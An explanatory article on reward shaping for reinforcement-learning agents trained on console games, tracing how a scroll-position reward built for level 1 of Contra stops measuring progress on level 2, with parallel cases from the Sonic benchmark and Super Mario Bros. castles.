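# Reward shaping from game memory, and why it fails when the game's layout changes

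## Reinforcement learning, shaping and rewards read from game memory

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, reward shaping means adding extra rewards so that the program gets some feedback on the way to a goal as well as on reaching it. People who train programs on old console games often build these rewards from numbers in the console's memory, such as how far the screen has scrolled or how much health a boss has left. Such a reward can work on one level of a game and stop matching progress on the next, where the path runs in another direction or the way forward depends on something else.

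### The basic terms

A character starts on square 0 of a row of six squares, numbered 0 to 5, and a flag is on square 5. The program that controls the character is the agent. Everything else, including the wall at the left end, is the environment. In this example, the environment's state is the number of the character's square. The agent picks an action, left or right. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a numerical reward, which is 1 for the move that reaches the flag and 0 for every other move. Each such step is a transition, which consists of the old state, the action, the reward and the new state. For example, (2, right, 0, 3) is a transition, and (4, right, 1, 5) is the one that ends the episode. The character then goes back to square 0 and a new episode begins.

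What the agent has to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards weighted down. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. Set γ to 0.9. A character that walks straight to the flag needs five moves, of which only the fifth earns anything, and its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A character that bumps into the wall twice before setting off needs seven moves and gets 0.9⁶, about 0.53. So discounting favours the shorter route, although no rule about speed appears anywhere in the reward.

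Murphy works through the two extremes of γ on a similar corridor. With γ at 1, every route that eventually reaches the flag has the same return, so the agent has no incentive to take a shorter one. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so on squares 0 to 3 moving left and moving right both have a value of zero.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal policy earns the highest expected return under a given reward and environment. The return is an expectation because most games, and most agents while they learn, involve some chance. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to move right on every square. This policy may stop being optimal if the flag is moved to the other end or the reward is for something other than reaching it.

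### Why a reward at the end of a level is hard to learn from

According to Stable Retro's *Game Integration*, a guide to turning console games into training environments, the ideal reward would be one point for beating the game, because beating the game is the only way to maximise it. *Game Integration* also describes this reward as impractical, because existing algorithms make no progress when a reward is so hard to get.

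In the corridor, an agent that has never reached the flag has only received rewards of zero, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another, and a simple learner moves at random. If the flag is N squares away and there is a harmless wall behind the start, a random walker needs N(N + 1) moves on average to reach the flag. That is 30 moves for the small corridor and 10,100 for one with the flag a hundred squares away, which is slow but feasible.

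In most games, a wrong move can kill the character. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017), a study of learning from rare rewards, illustrates this case with a chain of states. The agent has two actions in each state. The correct action moves it one step along the chain, the wrong one ends the episode, and only the last state carries a reward. The number of episodes a random explorer needs to reach the reward grows exponentially with the chain's length. If a level takes twenty correct choices in a row, a player who flips a coin each time succeeds about once in a million attempts.

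*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) makes the same calculation for DeepSea, a standard test on an N-by-N grid, where random play finds the single treasure with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode. Repeating one action does not work either, because the action that moves right differs from cell to cell. A real platform level is probably somewhere between the harmless corridor and these grids, since holding right often gets a character some distance before the first pit or enemy.

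Delay causes a second problem, even for an agent that sometimes finishes the level, because discounting shrinks rewards that arrive late. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) introduced a benchmark on the Sonic the Hedgehog games in *Gotta Learn Fast*. Each agent step lasts about a fifteenth of a second, and one of the learning algorithms they ran used a discount factor of 0.99. With that factor, a reward of 1 that arrives after 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of play, adds about 0.00004 to the return at the start of the level. Murphy's rule of thumb is that a discount factor of 1 − 1/T suits an agent that expects to live for about T steps. For 0.99, T is 100 steps, or less than seven seconds of Sonic. The benchmark includes a bonus for finishing a level quickly, but Nichol and colleagues note in a footnote that agents may be unable to use it because of this discounting.

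### The task reward and the shaping term

The task reward is given for achieving the designer's goal, such as 1 for reaching the flag. When that reward comes late, designers usually speed up learning by adding a shaping term, which is an extra reward for something that happens sooner. If r is the task reward and F the shaping term, the agent trains on r + F.

In the corridor, let F be 0.1 for every move to the right and 0 for every move to the left. About half of an untrained agent's moves now earn a reward, and those are the moves toward the flag. Within its first few steps, the agent can learn that right is better than left on square 0, even if it has never reached the flag. Without F, it could learn this only after a rare success, as the value of reaching the flag spread backwards to square 0.

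*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states formally that adding a shaping term to the task reward defines a new decision problem, and that a policy that is optimal in the new problem may be suboptimal in the old one. This happens in the corridor if γ stays at 0.9, the bonus for moving right rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and episodes have no time limit. From square 4, stepping onto the flag earns 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and ends the episode. Stepping back to square 3 and forward again forever earns 0.3 on every second move, for a discounted total of about 1.42. The optimal policy under the new reward is therefore to walk up to the flag and never touch it. With the bonus at 0.1, the same pacing is worth only about 0.47, against 1.1 for finishing, so the agent goes to the flag as the designer intended.

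The pacing character scores zero on the task reward, however high its total on the combined reward. The two parts need separate names because the task reward is the standard of success, while a shaping term is only a means to it, and a rising total during training may come from either. Shaping is ad hoc when designers choose the term by judgement, without checking that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A safer kind uses a potential function, which assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that adding the change in this number from the start of a move to its end does not alter which policies are optimal.

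### How console memory becomes a reward

An emulator is a program that reproduces an old console. It stores the console's working memory as an array of bytes, so anyone can read that memory while the game runs. Each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255, and its address is its position in the array. A memory variable is a value at a fixed address.

Hobbyists have mapped many games in this way. Data Crystal's *Contra (NES)/RAM map* is such a list for Contra, a run-and-gun shooter on the Nintendo Entertainment System. Address 30 (all addresses here are hexadecimal) holds the current level, and address 32 holds the first player's remaining lives. Address 3b changes from 0 to 1 when the player defeats the level's boss. The scroll position, which records how far the camera has moved through the level, takes up two bytes. Address 64 counts whole screens, and address 65 counts pixels within the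 current screen, from 0 to 255. A designer can use memory values like these for either part of a reward. The boss flag closely matches what the designer wants the player to achieve, whereas the scroll position gives only a rough estimate of the player's progress.

Gym Retro, which OpenAI released for research on reinforcement learning, packages such knowledge so that an agent can train on it. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* lists ready-made integrations for about 1,000 games. OpenAI archived the project in May 2026, but its successor, Stable Retro, uses the same kinds of file. An integration has three parts that matter here, besides the game itself:

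- The save state is a snapshot of the entire console at one moment, usually the first playable moment of a level. Every episode starts by restoring it.
- The data file, `data.json`, gives names to memory variables and records the address and number format of each.
- The scenario file, `scenario.json`, uses those names to define the reward and the condition that ends an episode.

Gym Retro's *Game Integration* gives a complete set of files for Airstriker, a small shooting game. The data file names three variables, for the score, the lives and the end of the game. The scenario file gives a reward of 1 for each point scored, and ends the episode when the game-over variable equals 1 and no lives remain. The agent does not need to see these numbers. In the Sonic benchmark, for instance, it receives only the screen image, and the environment uses the memory variables to calculate its reward and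 end the episode.

At each step, the software takes the change in every variable listed under the scenario's reward. It multiplies a rise by the `reward` coefficient and a fall by the `penalty` coefficient, then adds up the results. The penalty is easy to forget, but it matters in some games because they store each digit of the score at its own address. When the score goes from 19 to 20, the tens digit rises by 1 and the units digit falls by 9. With weights of 10 and 1 and matching penalties, the reward is 10 − 9 = 1, which equals the one point gained. Without the penalties, the agent receives a reward of 10 for that point.

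Here is a pair of lines that pays for progress through Contra, the first from a data file and the second from a scenario file:

```
"info":   {"xscroll": {"address": 100, "type": ">u2"}}
"reward": {"variables": {"xscroll": {"reward": 0.1}}}
```

Address 100 is the decimal form of hexadecimal 64. The code `>u2` makes the software read two bytes as one unsigned number, with the more significant byte first, so the value is 256 times the screen count plus the pixel count. If the camera moves from pixel 254 of screen 2 to pixel 1 of screen 3, the variable goes from 766 to 769 and the agent receives 0.3. If the file named only the pixel byte, the same movement would look like a fall of 253. Real projects combine several such terms. For example, the developer kaihe's first Contra reward included position, score and lives lost (*1. Baseline*, 2026).

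To find the right address, Stable Retro's guide recommends searching memory while playing, then overwriting the candidate value to see whether the game responds, since many values have copies that have no effect. Even then, if the data file gives the score too many bytes, the score may look normal until a later level, where the game uses the neighbouring bytes for something else and the score suddenly becomes enormous. A game-over variable can also trigger by mistake when the game switches levels. To catch such errors, the guide recommends playing several levels in a row before trusting the numbers, and it gives the same advice for any reward that uses something other than the score.

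Score can be a poor reward because some games let a player stand still and earn points forever from an enemy that keeps reappearing. This is one reason to reward position instead, but position works as a reward only under an assumption about the game's objective. PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym* rewards the change in Mario's horizontal position, with penalties for time and dying, and its documentation states that the reward "assumes the objective of the game is to move as far right as possible". Nichol and colleagues likewise made the total reward in their Sonic benchmark proportional to horizontal distance from the start, with a separate bonus for finishing.

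The assumption concerns level structure, meaning a level's layout and rules, such as the direction of travel, how rooms connect and what a player must do to advance. The two lines for Contra contain only an address, a number format and a coefficient, so they reward increases in the same two bytes on every level. In *6. The First Setback*, kaihe (2026) found that the scroll value no longer measured continuous progress on the second level of Contra. A reward read from memory is based on changes in a number, so it tracks progress only while that number does.

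## A reward built for level 1 of Contra, and its failure on level 2

In the development log *Contra Agent*, kaihe describes training a program to play Contra from the screen image alone. The first agent dates from 22 February 2026, and the reward failed on level 2 less than four weeks later. The log records reward formulas, memory addresses and failed attempts, which few hobby projects do. But it is one developer's diary, and most agents got only one or two test episodes. Results are also hard to compare between chapters because the available actions, the length of each action and the starting points changed.

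### The baseline reward

For the first agent, kaihe used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The agent received four recent greyscale images and chose one of seven actions. Each action lasted four frames, so the agent made about fifteen decisions a second. Training took 32 million decisions across 32 copies of the game, or about 25 days of play in total. The discount factor was 0.99.

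The reward at each step was the sum of six terms:

| Term | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | clamp(x_delta, 0, 3) × 0.1 | Encourage movement to the right |
| Score | Any rise in the game's score | Encourage kills and pickups |
| Idle penalty | −0.05 per step after 20 idle steps | Discourage loitering |
| Death penalty | −20 per life lost | Discourage dying |
| Timeout penalty | −50 if the episode reaches 4,000 steps | Prevent endless stalling |
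| Win bonus | +100 if the game ends with lives left | Reward beating the level |

In the distance term, x_delta is the change in the scroll position since the previous step. The clamp turns negative values into 0 and values above 3 into 3, so the term adds at most 0.3 to the reward per step. A step counts as idle if the agent does not move past its furthest point so far, even if the character is jumping or shooting.

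The win bonus is the term in this list closest to a task reward, because kaihe wanted the agent to beat the level. The other terms are ad hoc shaping, even if some turn out to be potential-based.

The clamp already affects the reward on level 1. The camera usually scrolls by 0 or 1 pixel per frame, according to Data Crystal, so a character running steadily to the right moves it 4 pixels in a four-frame step but is rewarded for only 3. A full-speed run therefore earns 0.3 per step, the same as a run that is a quarter slower. At full speed, crossing a 256-pixel screen takes 64 steps and earns 64 × 0.3 = 19.2. If the camera never moves more than 3 pixels in a step, every pixel earns its full 0.1, for a total of 25.6.

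In the log's test results, the agent earned 216.9 in distance reward over 2,838 pixels in one episode and 234.9 over 3,072 in another. Both work out to about 19.6 per screen, which is within this range but close to the bottom, so the agent must have been running at full speed nearly all the time. Kaihe's estimate of about 300 for a whole level matches a rate of 0.1 per pixel with no clamp.

### The first agent reaches the boss

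Level 1 is 13 screens long, and each screen is 256 pixels wide, according to *Retro Game Internals*, Tomorrow Corporation's series of articles on how the game works. The camera therefore reaches the last screen, where the boss is, at a scroll position of 3,072 (12 × 256). The baseline agent's two test episodes both ended in game over, one at exactly 3,072 and the other 234 pixels short of it. Kaihe says the agent ran, jumped and shot well on the way but consistently failed to beat the boss.

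The death penalty also seems to have missed one death in each of these episodes. Distance and score together came to 314.9 in the first episode and 329.9 in the second, but the total rewards were 42.5 and 50.5 lower, at 272.4 and 279.4. Two lost lives at 20 points each, plus 50 idle steps in the first episode and 210 in the second, would give exactly these differences. However, a player who starts with three lives has to lose all three to reach game over. The likely explanation is that the byte for the first player's lives in the memory map is already 0 during the last life and stays at 0 on game over, so a penalty that depends on a fall in this byte would miss the final death.

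Kaihe blamed the agent's failure against the boss on a laser that it always picked up shortly before the fight. Any pickup adds a little to the score, so the score term rewarded the agent for taking it. But the laser replaces the Spread Gun, which fires five bullets in a fan and suits this boss much better. The harm from the swap comes hundreds of steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 300 steps away counts for about 5% of its size at the moment of the pickup. Kaihe also pointed to another developer's PPO agent that avoids the laser and beats the boss.

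The agent was also handicapped by its controls. None of its seven actions let it fire while moving or jumping, and running while shooting is a basic tactic in Contra. Both explanations could be true, and kaihe never trained agents to test them separately.

For the next run, described in *2. Enhance Boss Fight Training* (2026), the developer made every movement fire as well and started some episodes just before the boss. However, a bug held the fire button down without ever releasing it. Contra's default rifle fires only once per press, so the agent fired only one bullet. In both test episodes that began at the start of the level, it scored 0 and got no further than 1,983 pixels. The bug wasted a complete training run of about 32 million steps.

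Still, the new starting point shows that even on level 1, scroll position doesn't track progress during the boss fight. The saved game began at scroll position 3,048, 24 pixels before the camera stops, so the distance term could add at most 2.4. After that, the agent earns no distance reward however well it fights, and the idle penalty starts after 20 steps. One test episode from this position ended with a total reward of −89.8, though the broken trigger explains much of that result.

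### Finding the boss's health in memory

Before training again, kaihe checked the actions with a random search. In *3. Action Test* (2026), the program tried 256 random sequences of 16 actions from the current position, each lasting 64 frames, or about a second of play. If all 256 ended in death, the program rewound the game and tried another route. This worked well on the way to the boss, because the score and the scroll position rose often enough for the program to tell good sequences from bad ones.

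It failed at the boss, which has several parts that each take many hits. The game awards points only when a part breaks. A random second of play rarely breaks one, so a sequence that landed three shots scored no higher than one that landed none. PPO's reward had the same gap, and kaihe decided to look for the boss's health in memory.

To find it, the developer compared recordings of human play with all 2,048 bytes of the console's working memory, looking for bytes that changed whenever a bullet hit. *4. Action Test* (2026) lists three, with decimal addresses:

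- 1412 holds the health of the left cannon, about 16 hits.
- 1414 holds the health of the main core, about 32 hits.
- 1415 holds the health of the right cannon, about 16 hits.

Each hit lowers the matching byte by 1, and kaihe added a reward of +1 per hit. Destroying all three parts takes about 64 hits, so this adds about 64 points of reward, spread across a fight that previously gave reward for a few score increases and a bonus for winning at the end.

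The numbers match the game's own code. Miceli (2023) published nes-contra-us, a disassembly of Contra that translates its machine code into readable instructions. It can be used to rebuild the American version byte for byte. The project's *Enemy Glossary* lists the boss's cannons at 16 health each and the armoured door between them at 32.

With the hit counters in its scoring, the search beat the boss when the character started the fight with the Spread Gun. With the default rifle, it kept reaching positions where every continuation ended in death. This supports kaihe's view that the weapon mattered, although the result comes from a search program, not a trained agent.

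### The same win rate with less training

The developer then redesigned the actions, using 55 recorded sessions of human play. People pressed fire on only 29.4% of frames and typically held a combination of buttons for about seven frames. In *5. Better Action Space* (2026), kaihe replaced the old actions with the seven button combinations people used most, apart from pressing nothing, and lengthened each action from four frames to eight. With the same effort, the random search reached an average distance of 2,059 pixels, up from 709.

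kaihe then trained two PPO agents with these settings, one with the boss-hit reward and one without. Both agents' episodes began at various points along the level and in the boss arena. The agent with the reward won 80% of its games after 64 million steps, while the other needed 140 million. Both eventually settled at the same performance, and kaihe concluded that the extra reward speeds up learning without changing what the agent learns.

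This is the best-controlled result in the log, because the two runs differed only in the boss-hit reward. But there was only one run of each kind, and PPO runs with identical settings can learn at quite different speeds, so some of the gap may be luck. The equal win rates support the first half of kaihe's conclusion better than the second, because two agents can win equally often but play differently, for example by attacking the cannons in a different order.

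The agent without the boss-hit reward also learned to win, so the hit counters cannot be why level 1 became beatable after the baseline failed. The new actions, the varied starting points and the much longer training are all possible reasons, but these changes were made at the same time.

The health counters had roughly halved the training needed, so Kaihe concluded that it was worth finding the equivalent counters in memory for the next level.

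### What level 2 did to the old reward

Level 2 takes place inside a base. The camera is behind the character, who fights in one room at a time and then walks forward, into the screen, to reach the next. In the chapter on this level, kaihe reports that the scroll value is now a room index that jumps by 256 when the player enters a new room. Every room has a core that the player must hit eight times before the door opens, and the old reward terms give no feedback while the player does this.

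When the player enters a new room on level 2, the scroll value jumps by 256, and the baseline formula gives a reward of clamp(256, 0, 3) × 0.1 = 0.3. Crossing a screen of the same nominal width on level 1 gives between 19.2 and 25.6, at least 64 times as much for the same change in the scroll value. The disassembly's documentation lists enemies for five ordinary rooms on level 2, and five jumps give 1.5 points for nearly the whole level. The better of the two baseline episodes on level 1 earned 234.9 points.

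Removing the clamp would correct the size of the reward, since a jump of 256 at 0.1 per pixel is 25.6, the same as for slowly crossing a screen on level 1. But the agent would receive all of it at once, after it had already broken the core and walked through the door. On level 1, a few steps to the right earn some reward, and an untrained agent takes such steps constantly. Inside a room on level 2, no movement changes the scroll value, so the agent learns nothing from the distance term until it has solved the room by some other means.

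Judging by its formula, the idle penalty works even worse on level 2, because it penalizes the agent for the time it needs to break the core. The log has no data on the penalty's effect there. The furthest distance cannot increase until the core breaks, so every step after the first 20 in a room counts as idle. An agent that stands still and shoots the core loses 0.05 per step, as much as one that wanders about. On level 1, the penalty did separate running from loitering, at least until the boss.

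The 0.3 for a new room offsets six penalised steps. To avoid a net loss on these two terms, the agent would have to clear the room within 26 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Eight shots alone take more than a second at the rate of fire that kaihe measured, and the player also has to line up with the core and survive. If a room takes ten seconds, the agent spends about 150 steps there and is penalised on 130 of them. The two terms then add up to 0.3 − 6.5 = −6.2 for clearing the room.

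These penalties are generally too small to make an early death attractive. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of −0.05 penalties totals −5, while losing a life subtracts 20. The last life may be an exception. If the penalty for losing a life is not applied to the final death, as the level 1 totals suggest, then dying on the last life brings no penalty and stops the idle penalty. An agent that could not break the core would then get a slightly higher return by dying quickly. Kaihe does not report such behaviour, and any points from shooting soldiers would favour staying alive.

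The score, death and win terms kept their meaning on level 2. Points still came from kills, and the lives byte still counted lives. But these terms gave the agent little guidance about the core. It could learn from them to shoot soldiers and avoid getting shot, and still remain in the first room.

The figures above use the baseline formula with four-frame actions. By the time kaihe reached level 2, the project had switched to eight frames per action for level 1, and the log does not record whether the clamp changed too. If it stayed at 3, a full-speed run on level 1 would earn only 9.6 per screen, since the camera would move 8 pixels for every 0.3 of reward, while the jump between rooms would still add 0.3.

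### What the memory map shows

None of the addresses changed between the two levels. On level 2, the game still stored the scroll position as the memory map describes, with the screen number at `$64` and the pixel count at `$65` (the dollar sign marks a hexadecimal address).

When the character runs right on level 1, the combined value of the two bytes rises smoothly. It jumps by exactly 256 when `$64` goes up by 1 and `$65` does not change, which fits a level made of separate rooms, like level 2, with no positions between screens. The number counts screens on both levels, but the player's movement raises it directly only on level 1, where a screen is a stretch of ground to cross. On level 2, a screen is a room that opens once the player destroys what is in it.

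Two other bytes would have told the reward code which kind of level it was running on. Each level has a block of settings, described in nes-contra-us' *Level Headers*. The first setting, at `$40`, records whether the level is outdoors or indoors. The second, at `$41`, records whether an outdoor level scrolls horizontally or vertically. Together with the layouts that kaihe lists in *10. Search to Win the Game* (2026), they divide the game as follows:

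| Levels | `$40` | `$41` | How the player advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 (outdoor) | 0 (horizontal) | Runs to the right |
| 3 | 0 (outdoor) | 1 (vertical) | Climbs a waterfall |
| 2, 4 | 1 (indoor) | 0 (not used) | Destroys the cores, then walks into the screen |

`$40` changes to 128 in the boss rooms of the indoor levels and while the player walks between rooms. The baseline reward used neither byte. It applied the formula for the first row of the table everywhere. Five of the eight levels belong to that row, so the distance term might have seemed to carry over well in a test on level 5.

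The boss-hit term had a different problem. The three addresses that kaihe found can hold the health of enemies other than the boss. Data Crystal's map shows a 16-byte array starting at `$578` (1400 in decimal), which holds the health of up to 16 enemies. Addresses 1412, 1414 and 1415 are slots 12, 14 and 15, counting from 0. The boss's parts occupy those slots during the fight, and at other times the game can put other enemies there.

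According to Tomorrow Corporation, the game stores its data like this because the full address of an object is too large for the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on. It is easier to write the address of an array into the program and keep only the slot number in a register. So the game keeps one array for the health of all enemies, another for their horizontal positions, and so on, and reuses a slot once its enemy is gone.

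Suppose a soldier occupies slot 15. An ordinary soldier has 1 health, so killing him lowers byte 1415 from 1 to 0. A formula that rewards any fall in this byte gives +1, the same as for a hit on the boss's right cannon. On level 2, the slot could hold a wall turret with 4 health or a rolling grenade with 5. On level 3, the boss's arms take up ten of the sixteen slots, according to TASVideos, a site about speedruns made with emulator tools.

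Empty slots can cause larger errors. In kaihe's later code, shown in *9. Fixed Anchor for Save and Load* (2026), a value of 240 or more marks an empty slot. If a soldier with 1 health then appears there, the byte falls by at least 239. The later code ignores such changes, but a hit counter without this check would give more reward for the soldier's arrival than for the whole boss fight. The log has no record of how the level 1 reward handled this, or of whether it counted hits only in the boss arena.

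Even the right slot of the health array may not hold a boss's real health. The boss of level 2 is a large eye that takes 16 hits. According to nes-contra-us, the game keeps this boss's real health in another array and sets its entry in the health array to 1, so that every hit triggers a metallic sound. Data Crystal's map places that other array at `$5b8` and describes it as spare space whose use depends on the type of enemy. A developer who had learned on level 1 that boss health is in the array at `$578` would watch the wrong byte on level 2.

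The game stores progress through the indoor levels at addresses that the old reward did not use. Byte `$86` counts the cores the player must still destroy before moving on, and `$37` changes from 0 to 1 when the room is clear. Unlike the room index, these bytes describe the obstacle itself. But they change only when a core breaks, so they also provide no signal during the eight shots before that.

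### A repaired signal, and an agent that still did not learn

Kaihe's fix targeted those eight shots. The developer played level 2 by hand, used the recordings to find the health of each room's core, and gave the agent a small positive reward for every hit. This again rewarded something the player has to do to advance, but training still did not work.

In the log, kaihe attributes the failure to exploration. Like the flag at the end of the corridor, a reward for hitting the core has no effect until the agent first earns it. To earn it reliably, the agent has to move into position while avoiding enemy fire, and kaihe reports that it kept dying before it had landed enough hits to learn from. In the following chapter, *7. Behavior Cloning* (2026), the developer writes more generally that shaping may help a little but cannot make up for a policy that starts out random.

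Level 2 therefore involved two separate failures. First, the old reward stopped tracking progress, which anyone can check from the formula and the memory map without training an agent. Then the agent failed even with a new reward that did track progress. A designer who had seen only the first failure might expect the correct memory address to solve the problem, as it had seemed to on level 1.

Level 1 suited a reward for hits much better than level 2 did. The distance term led the agent to the boss, and some episodes began in the boss arena. The agent in the comparison could also learn to win without any reward for hits, so the reward sped up something PPO could already do. The log contains no evidence that PPO could clear a room on level 2 unaided.

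Destroying a core can also take more than eight well-aimed shots. The disassembly's notes describe a delay before the core opens, during which shots do no damage. Some cores are behind a plate that the player must destroy first, and large ones take 16 hits. An agent that fires at a closed core is aiming at the right target but earns nothing from a reward based on the core's health. This makes kaihe's explanation more plausible, because only some shots fired in the right direction do damage.

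But the evidence for it is thin. Every room has a core, including the first, so the agent did not have to travel far to find one. The log has no figures for training on level 2, not even the number of steps or runs. The most useful figure would be how often the agent hit a core. If it almost never did, exploration was the obstacle. If it hit cores regularly and did not improve, the cause must be something else, perhaps the size of the reward or an idle penalty that was still running.

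The agent may also have failed on level 2 because it could not press up. None of the seven actions in *5. Better Action Space* presses that button, because people playing level 1 rarely need it. On level 2, the player has to press up to walk into the screen and reach the next room. Kaihe does not say which actions the agent had on level 2. If it had the same seven, it could have broken the first core but could not have gone through the door, whatever its reward and however much it explored.

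After this setback, kaihe gave up on training PPO from scratch and planned to start from imitation of recorded human play. The developer also returned to random search, which later beat all eight levels. It used separate reward events for each kind of layout and returned to saved positions after mistakes.

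## How a memory variable stops measuring progress

A memory variable measures progress on a level if it rises as the player gets closer to finishing. Closeness here means the number of moves a competent player would still need, which can differ a lot from the distance on the map. A character beside the exit but behind a locked door may still have half the level to play.

The failure occurs when the agent moves to a new level and an increase in the variable no longer corresponds to getting closer to the end. The reward code is unchanged and still reads the correct value from the right address. This definition excludes ordinary bugs, such as a data file that gives the score too many bytes, which can be fixed by correcting the file.

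The link can break in at least five ways:

- The variable comes to count something else. Contra's scroll position counts pixels of ground on level 1 and rooms on level 2.
- Progress runs the other way for a while. In Labyrinth Zone, Act 2, a level of Sonic the Hedgehog, the player has to go left for some time before the route turns right again.
- A required step moves no variable in the reward. Some Sonic levels have a door that opens only when the player jumps on a button.
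- The variable resets or jumps. In some castles of Super Mario Bros., the game moves Mario back by four screens if he takes the wrong path.
- The new level offers an endless supply of the rewarded event. Contra has rocks that keep reappearing, so an agent that earns reward for every hit could go on earning it there.

If the variable doesn't change during a required step, the agent gets no feedback until it finds the step by chance, as in the corridor with a single flag. If the variable falls, correct moves reduce the agent's reward. It is worse if the agent can keep raising the variable forever, because an agent that never finishes may then get the highest return.

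### The Sonic benchmark and the levels it left out

The Sonic benchmark is still a useful case because its designers applied one position reward to dozens of levels and described where it did not fit, though its scores date from 2018 and are now outdated. Nichol and colleagues took 58 levels from three Sonic games and set aside 11 for testing. They wanted to measure how much experience on the other 47 helps an algorithm on a level it has never seen, so they needed scores that were comparable across levels.

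Leaving aside the bonus for finishing, the reward for a single step is

r = 9000 × (x′ − x) / L

where x and x′ are the character's horizontal positions before and after the step, and L is the horizontal distance from the start of the level to its finish. On a level 6,000 pixels long, each pixel to the right earns 1.5. On a level twice as long it earns 0.75. An agent that reaches the finish has collected 9,000 either way, and a move to the left costs as much as the same move to the right earns. The bonus starts at 1,000 and falls steadily to zero after 4,500 steps, or about five minutes, so an agent that finishes in 1,500 steps gets another 667.

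Dividing by L corrects the size of the reward if someone supplies the right L for each level, but it can't correct the direction. Nichol and colleagues dealt with direction through their choice of levels. They left out acts (the parts of a zone) that contained only boss fights or were incompatible with the reward. Where a level ends with a boss, they put the finish line before the fight. They explain that boss fights are fairly different from the rest of the game, and that they wanted to focus on exploration, navigation and speed.

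The reward fits these 58 levels partly because its designers picked levels that it fits. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it makes the benchmark weak evidence that a position reward would work on an arbitrary level. A developer who wants an agent to play a whole game can't pick levels this way. For example, kaihe had to get through level 2 of Contra to reach level 3.

Careful selection did not remove the problem within levels either. According to Nichol and colleagues, a player often has to go backwards for a long time. In their example, a successful path through the first part of Labyrinth Zone, Act 2, the character first runs right and earns reward, then has to go left and loses some of it. When it turns right again, it only regains the lost reward until it passes its earlier rightmost position. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 steps, to get from the first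 turn back to that position.

Discounting makes this detour look much worse than it is. Suppose the character runs at a constant speed, so that each step to the right gives a reward of 1 and each step to the left gives −1. At the turning point it can stand still, for a return of 0, or go left for ten seconds (150 steps) and then right. With a discount factor of 0.99, which the benchmark's PPO baseline used, the steps to the left add up to −77.9. The steps to the right add at most 22.1, even if the level went on forever, so standing still has the higher return.

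Under these assumptions, any backtrack longer than 69 steps, or 4.6 seconds, is a net loss. An agent that adds up the raw position reward over the whole level without discounting still does best by reaching the finish, but an agent that discounts at 0.99 does best by running to the turning point and stopping.

The benchmark's own learning algorithms trained on a modified version of the raw reward. They earned reward only for getting further right than before in the same episode, so they lost none by going left. Nichol and colleagues point out that even this version gives no information about when or how to go backwards. The agent receives no reward for 20 to 30 seconds, instead of a misleading one, and discounting reduces the value of any later reward to between 5% and 1% of its size, as measured from the turning point.

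Position reward also fails to register the progress made by opening a door. In Hydrocity Zone, Act 1, one of the 11 test levels, a door opens when the player jumps on a button. An agent that has just opened the door has collected exactly as much position reward as one standing in the same place and pushing against the closed door. In Mushroom Hill Zone, jumping on a lever throws a projectile into the air. The player then has to wait for the projectile to land on the lever again, which launches the character over an obstacle, but the agent earns no reward for waiting.

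It is hard to say how much these stretches lowered the agents' scores. Human players averaged 7,438 points on the test levels, while the best baseline, a PPO agent first trained on the other 47 levels, averaged 3,128. But people also understand what buttons and doors are for, so the reward doesn't explain the whole gap. Another hint comes from OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), where the winning team added a reward for reaching screens the agent had not seen before, which it could earn by moving in any direction. The team scored 4,692 on a new set of levels, against 4,070 for the same kind of PPO baseline. It also switched to colour images and added button combinations, so it is unclear which change helped.

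### Super Mario's looping castles

Super Mario Bros. stores Mario's horizontal position, x, in two bytes, which Data Crystal's *Super Mario Bros./RAM map* lists at `$6d` and `$86`. As with Contra's scroll position, the first byte counts pages of 256 pixels and the second counts pixels within the current page.

The training package gym-super-mario-bros reports this position as `x_pos`, measured from the left end of the stage. According to its PyPI page, the reward is the sum of the change in x, a penalty for each tick of the game clock and a penalty of 15 for dying, with no term for finishing the stage. The package then clips the total to between −15 and 15.

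This works on most stages because the exit is at the right-hand end, but World 4-4 is an exception. Super Mario Wiki's *World 4-4 (Super Mario Bros.)* describes a castle with two puzzles. In the first, the top path leads to the next hall and the bottom path leads back to the start of the puzzle. In the second, the bottom of three paths leads to the boss and the other two lead back. Later versions of the game play a chime to indicate whether the player chose correctly.

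Mario keeps running right even on the wrong path. At a certain page, the game checks whether he is standing on solid ground at the correct height. If he isn't, the game subtracts 4 from his page number, which lowers his x by 4 × 256 = 1,024. It also subtracts 4 from the page numbers of the screen's edges, so the picture scrolls on without a visible jump and Mario runs through the same stretch of corridor again.

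Clipping limits the penalty for the drop to 15, when the full drop would cancel the reward for the whole lap. An agent that runs in circles earns about 1,024 − 15 = 1,009 points per lap, minus the clock penalty, which can't exceed 400 over the entire attempt because the clock starts at 400. Five laps earn at least 4,600 points, and the castle is only a few thousand pixels long. Beating the boss ends the stage, so the agent can't earn any more reward.

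Mario's x also falls back to a small number when he dies and starts again, so a common precaution is to count any change too large for normal movement as zero. In World 4-4, this would remove even the 15-point penalty, and each lap would earn the full 1,024. The clip, this precaution and the clamp in kaihe's reward, which cut a jump of 256 down to 3, all suit levels where Mario moves a few pixels at a time.

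These figures come from the documented formula, not from a trained agent. An agent might or might not learn to loop, depending on which path it tries and how it trains. But an agent that sees only the screen is unlikely to notice the loop, because the second lap looks almost the same as the first. If it chose the bottom path once, it has no obvious reason to choose differently the next time.

Super Mario Wiki's *World 7-4 (Super Mario Bros.)* describes another maze in which the player has to choose the correct path. The choices come in groups of three, and if any of them is wrong, the game sends Mario back only after the third. After a mistake at the first choice, x therefore keeps rising through two more parts of the maze. The game counts the correct choices in a separate byte, `$06d9`, which the position reward does not use.

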